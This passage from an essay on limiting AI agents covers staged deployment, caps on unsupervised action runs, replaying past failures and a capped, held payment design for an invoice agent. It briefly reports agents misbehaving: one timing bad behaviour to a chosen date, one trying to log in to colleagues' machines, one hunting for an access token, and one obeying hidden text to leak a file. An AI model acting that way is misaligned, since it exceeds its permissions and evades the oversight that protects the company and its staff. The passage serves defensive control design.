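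Many developers instead prefer to start with isolation and relax it as evidence builds up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages: sandboxes during research, then closely monitored use inside the company, then public release with protection against misuse. Under Osogami's more exact rule, an agent may take T actions in a row without supervision once there is enough evidence that runs of T − 1 actions are very safe. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the longest permitted run and the evidence from shorter runs.

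Short runs may not reveal a danger that appears only in long ones. An agent could pay 99 invoices correctly and misdirect the hundredth, and Osogami acknowledges that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance. Osogami also suggests that the agent could count its own actions, but the cap would then depend on the system it is supposed to limit.

Developers can also test safeguards against past failures. Before OpenAI let staff use one internal model again, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' cloud machines without a good reason. This test is a sensible minimum, but safeguards that catch known failures may still miss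 new ones.

A third approach would regulate how much agency a system has, instead of what it can access or spend. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose measuring each part from patterns of activity inside the model, and adjusting those patterns to raise or lower it. Regulators could then set different limits for each industry, with a ceiling for dangers to society as a whole. Insurers could charge more for agents with high agency.

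Lower persistence could have helped at PocketOS, where the agent went looking for an access token after its first approach failed. It would also complement caps, because an agent that gives up easily is less likely to look for a way around them. But Boddy and Joseph's idea is still a proposal, and they say it needs testing across different agents and tasks. Low agency also doesn't prevent all damage, since an obedient agent with no persistence could still email the supplier file to a stranger if hidden text told it to.

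### A combined design for the invoice agent

The invoice agent's actions need different controls, because the four questions have different answers for each.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders | Allow inside a virtual machine with no open internet access | Reading does little harm if the data can't leave |
| Pay an established supplier up to $500 | Cap and delay | The loss is small, countable and usually recoverable |
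| Pay more than $500, or pay a new account | Clerk's approval | One mistake could be large or permanent |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No access | One change could redirect a much larger payment later |
| Write emails | No access | One message could leak every supplier's details |
| Sign contracts | No access | A small first payment could create a large debt |

The agent never logs in to the bank. As in the isolated design, it provides only an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount, but here the payment software, not the clerk, looks up the account. The agent doesn't need bank details, so the supplier records it reads don't include them.

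If an invoice has no order number, the agent can ask a separate program to send the supplier a fixed message asking for one. The agent chooses the invoice but can't change the wording or the address. This restores a useful part of email without giving the agent a way to send out a file.

The payment software caps each payment at $500 and the total from all copies of the agent at $5,000 in any 24 hours. It holds each payment until a clerk has had a full working day to cancel it. A fixed 72-hour hold would be simpler, but it could expire over a long weekend before a clerk had checked the payment. If the clerk misses something, the agent can misdirect at most $5,000 in any 24 hours, and the money goes to an established supplier that will probably return it. The main exception is a dishonest supplier, or a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's account.

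The software also warns the clerk when an approved invoice is about to become overdue, since no cap covers the harm of not paying.

Suppose the company receives 30 invoices a day, and 27 are for less than $500 and average $150 each. Those 27 total $4,050, which is within the daily cap. The clerk approves the other three, plus any payments to new accounts, and looks over the held payments. The clerk is much more likely to consider three decisions a day carefully than 30, because people tend to approve long runs of permission prompts without reading them closely.

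The company should start with the fully isolated design, in which the clerk makes every payment. At 30 invoices a day, 20 working days provide 600 cases. If the agent gets all 600 right, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below 0.5%, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That would be a good reason to let the agent make the small payments itself, but not to remove the caps, because a month of ordinary invoices shows very little about what it will do with a malicious one.
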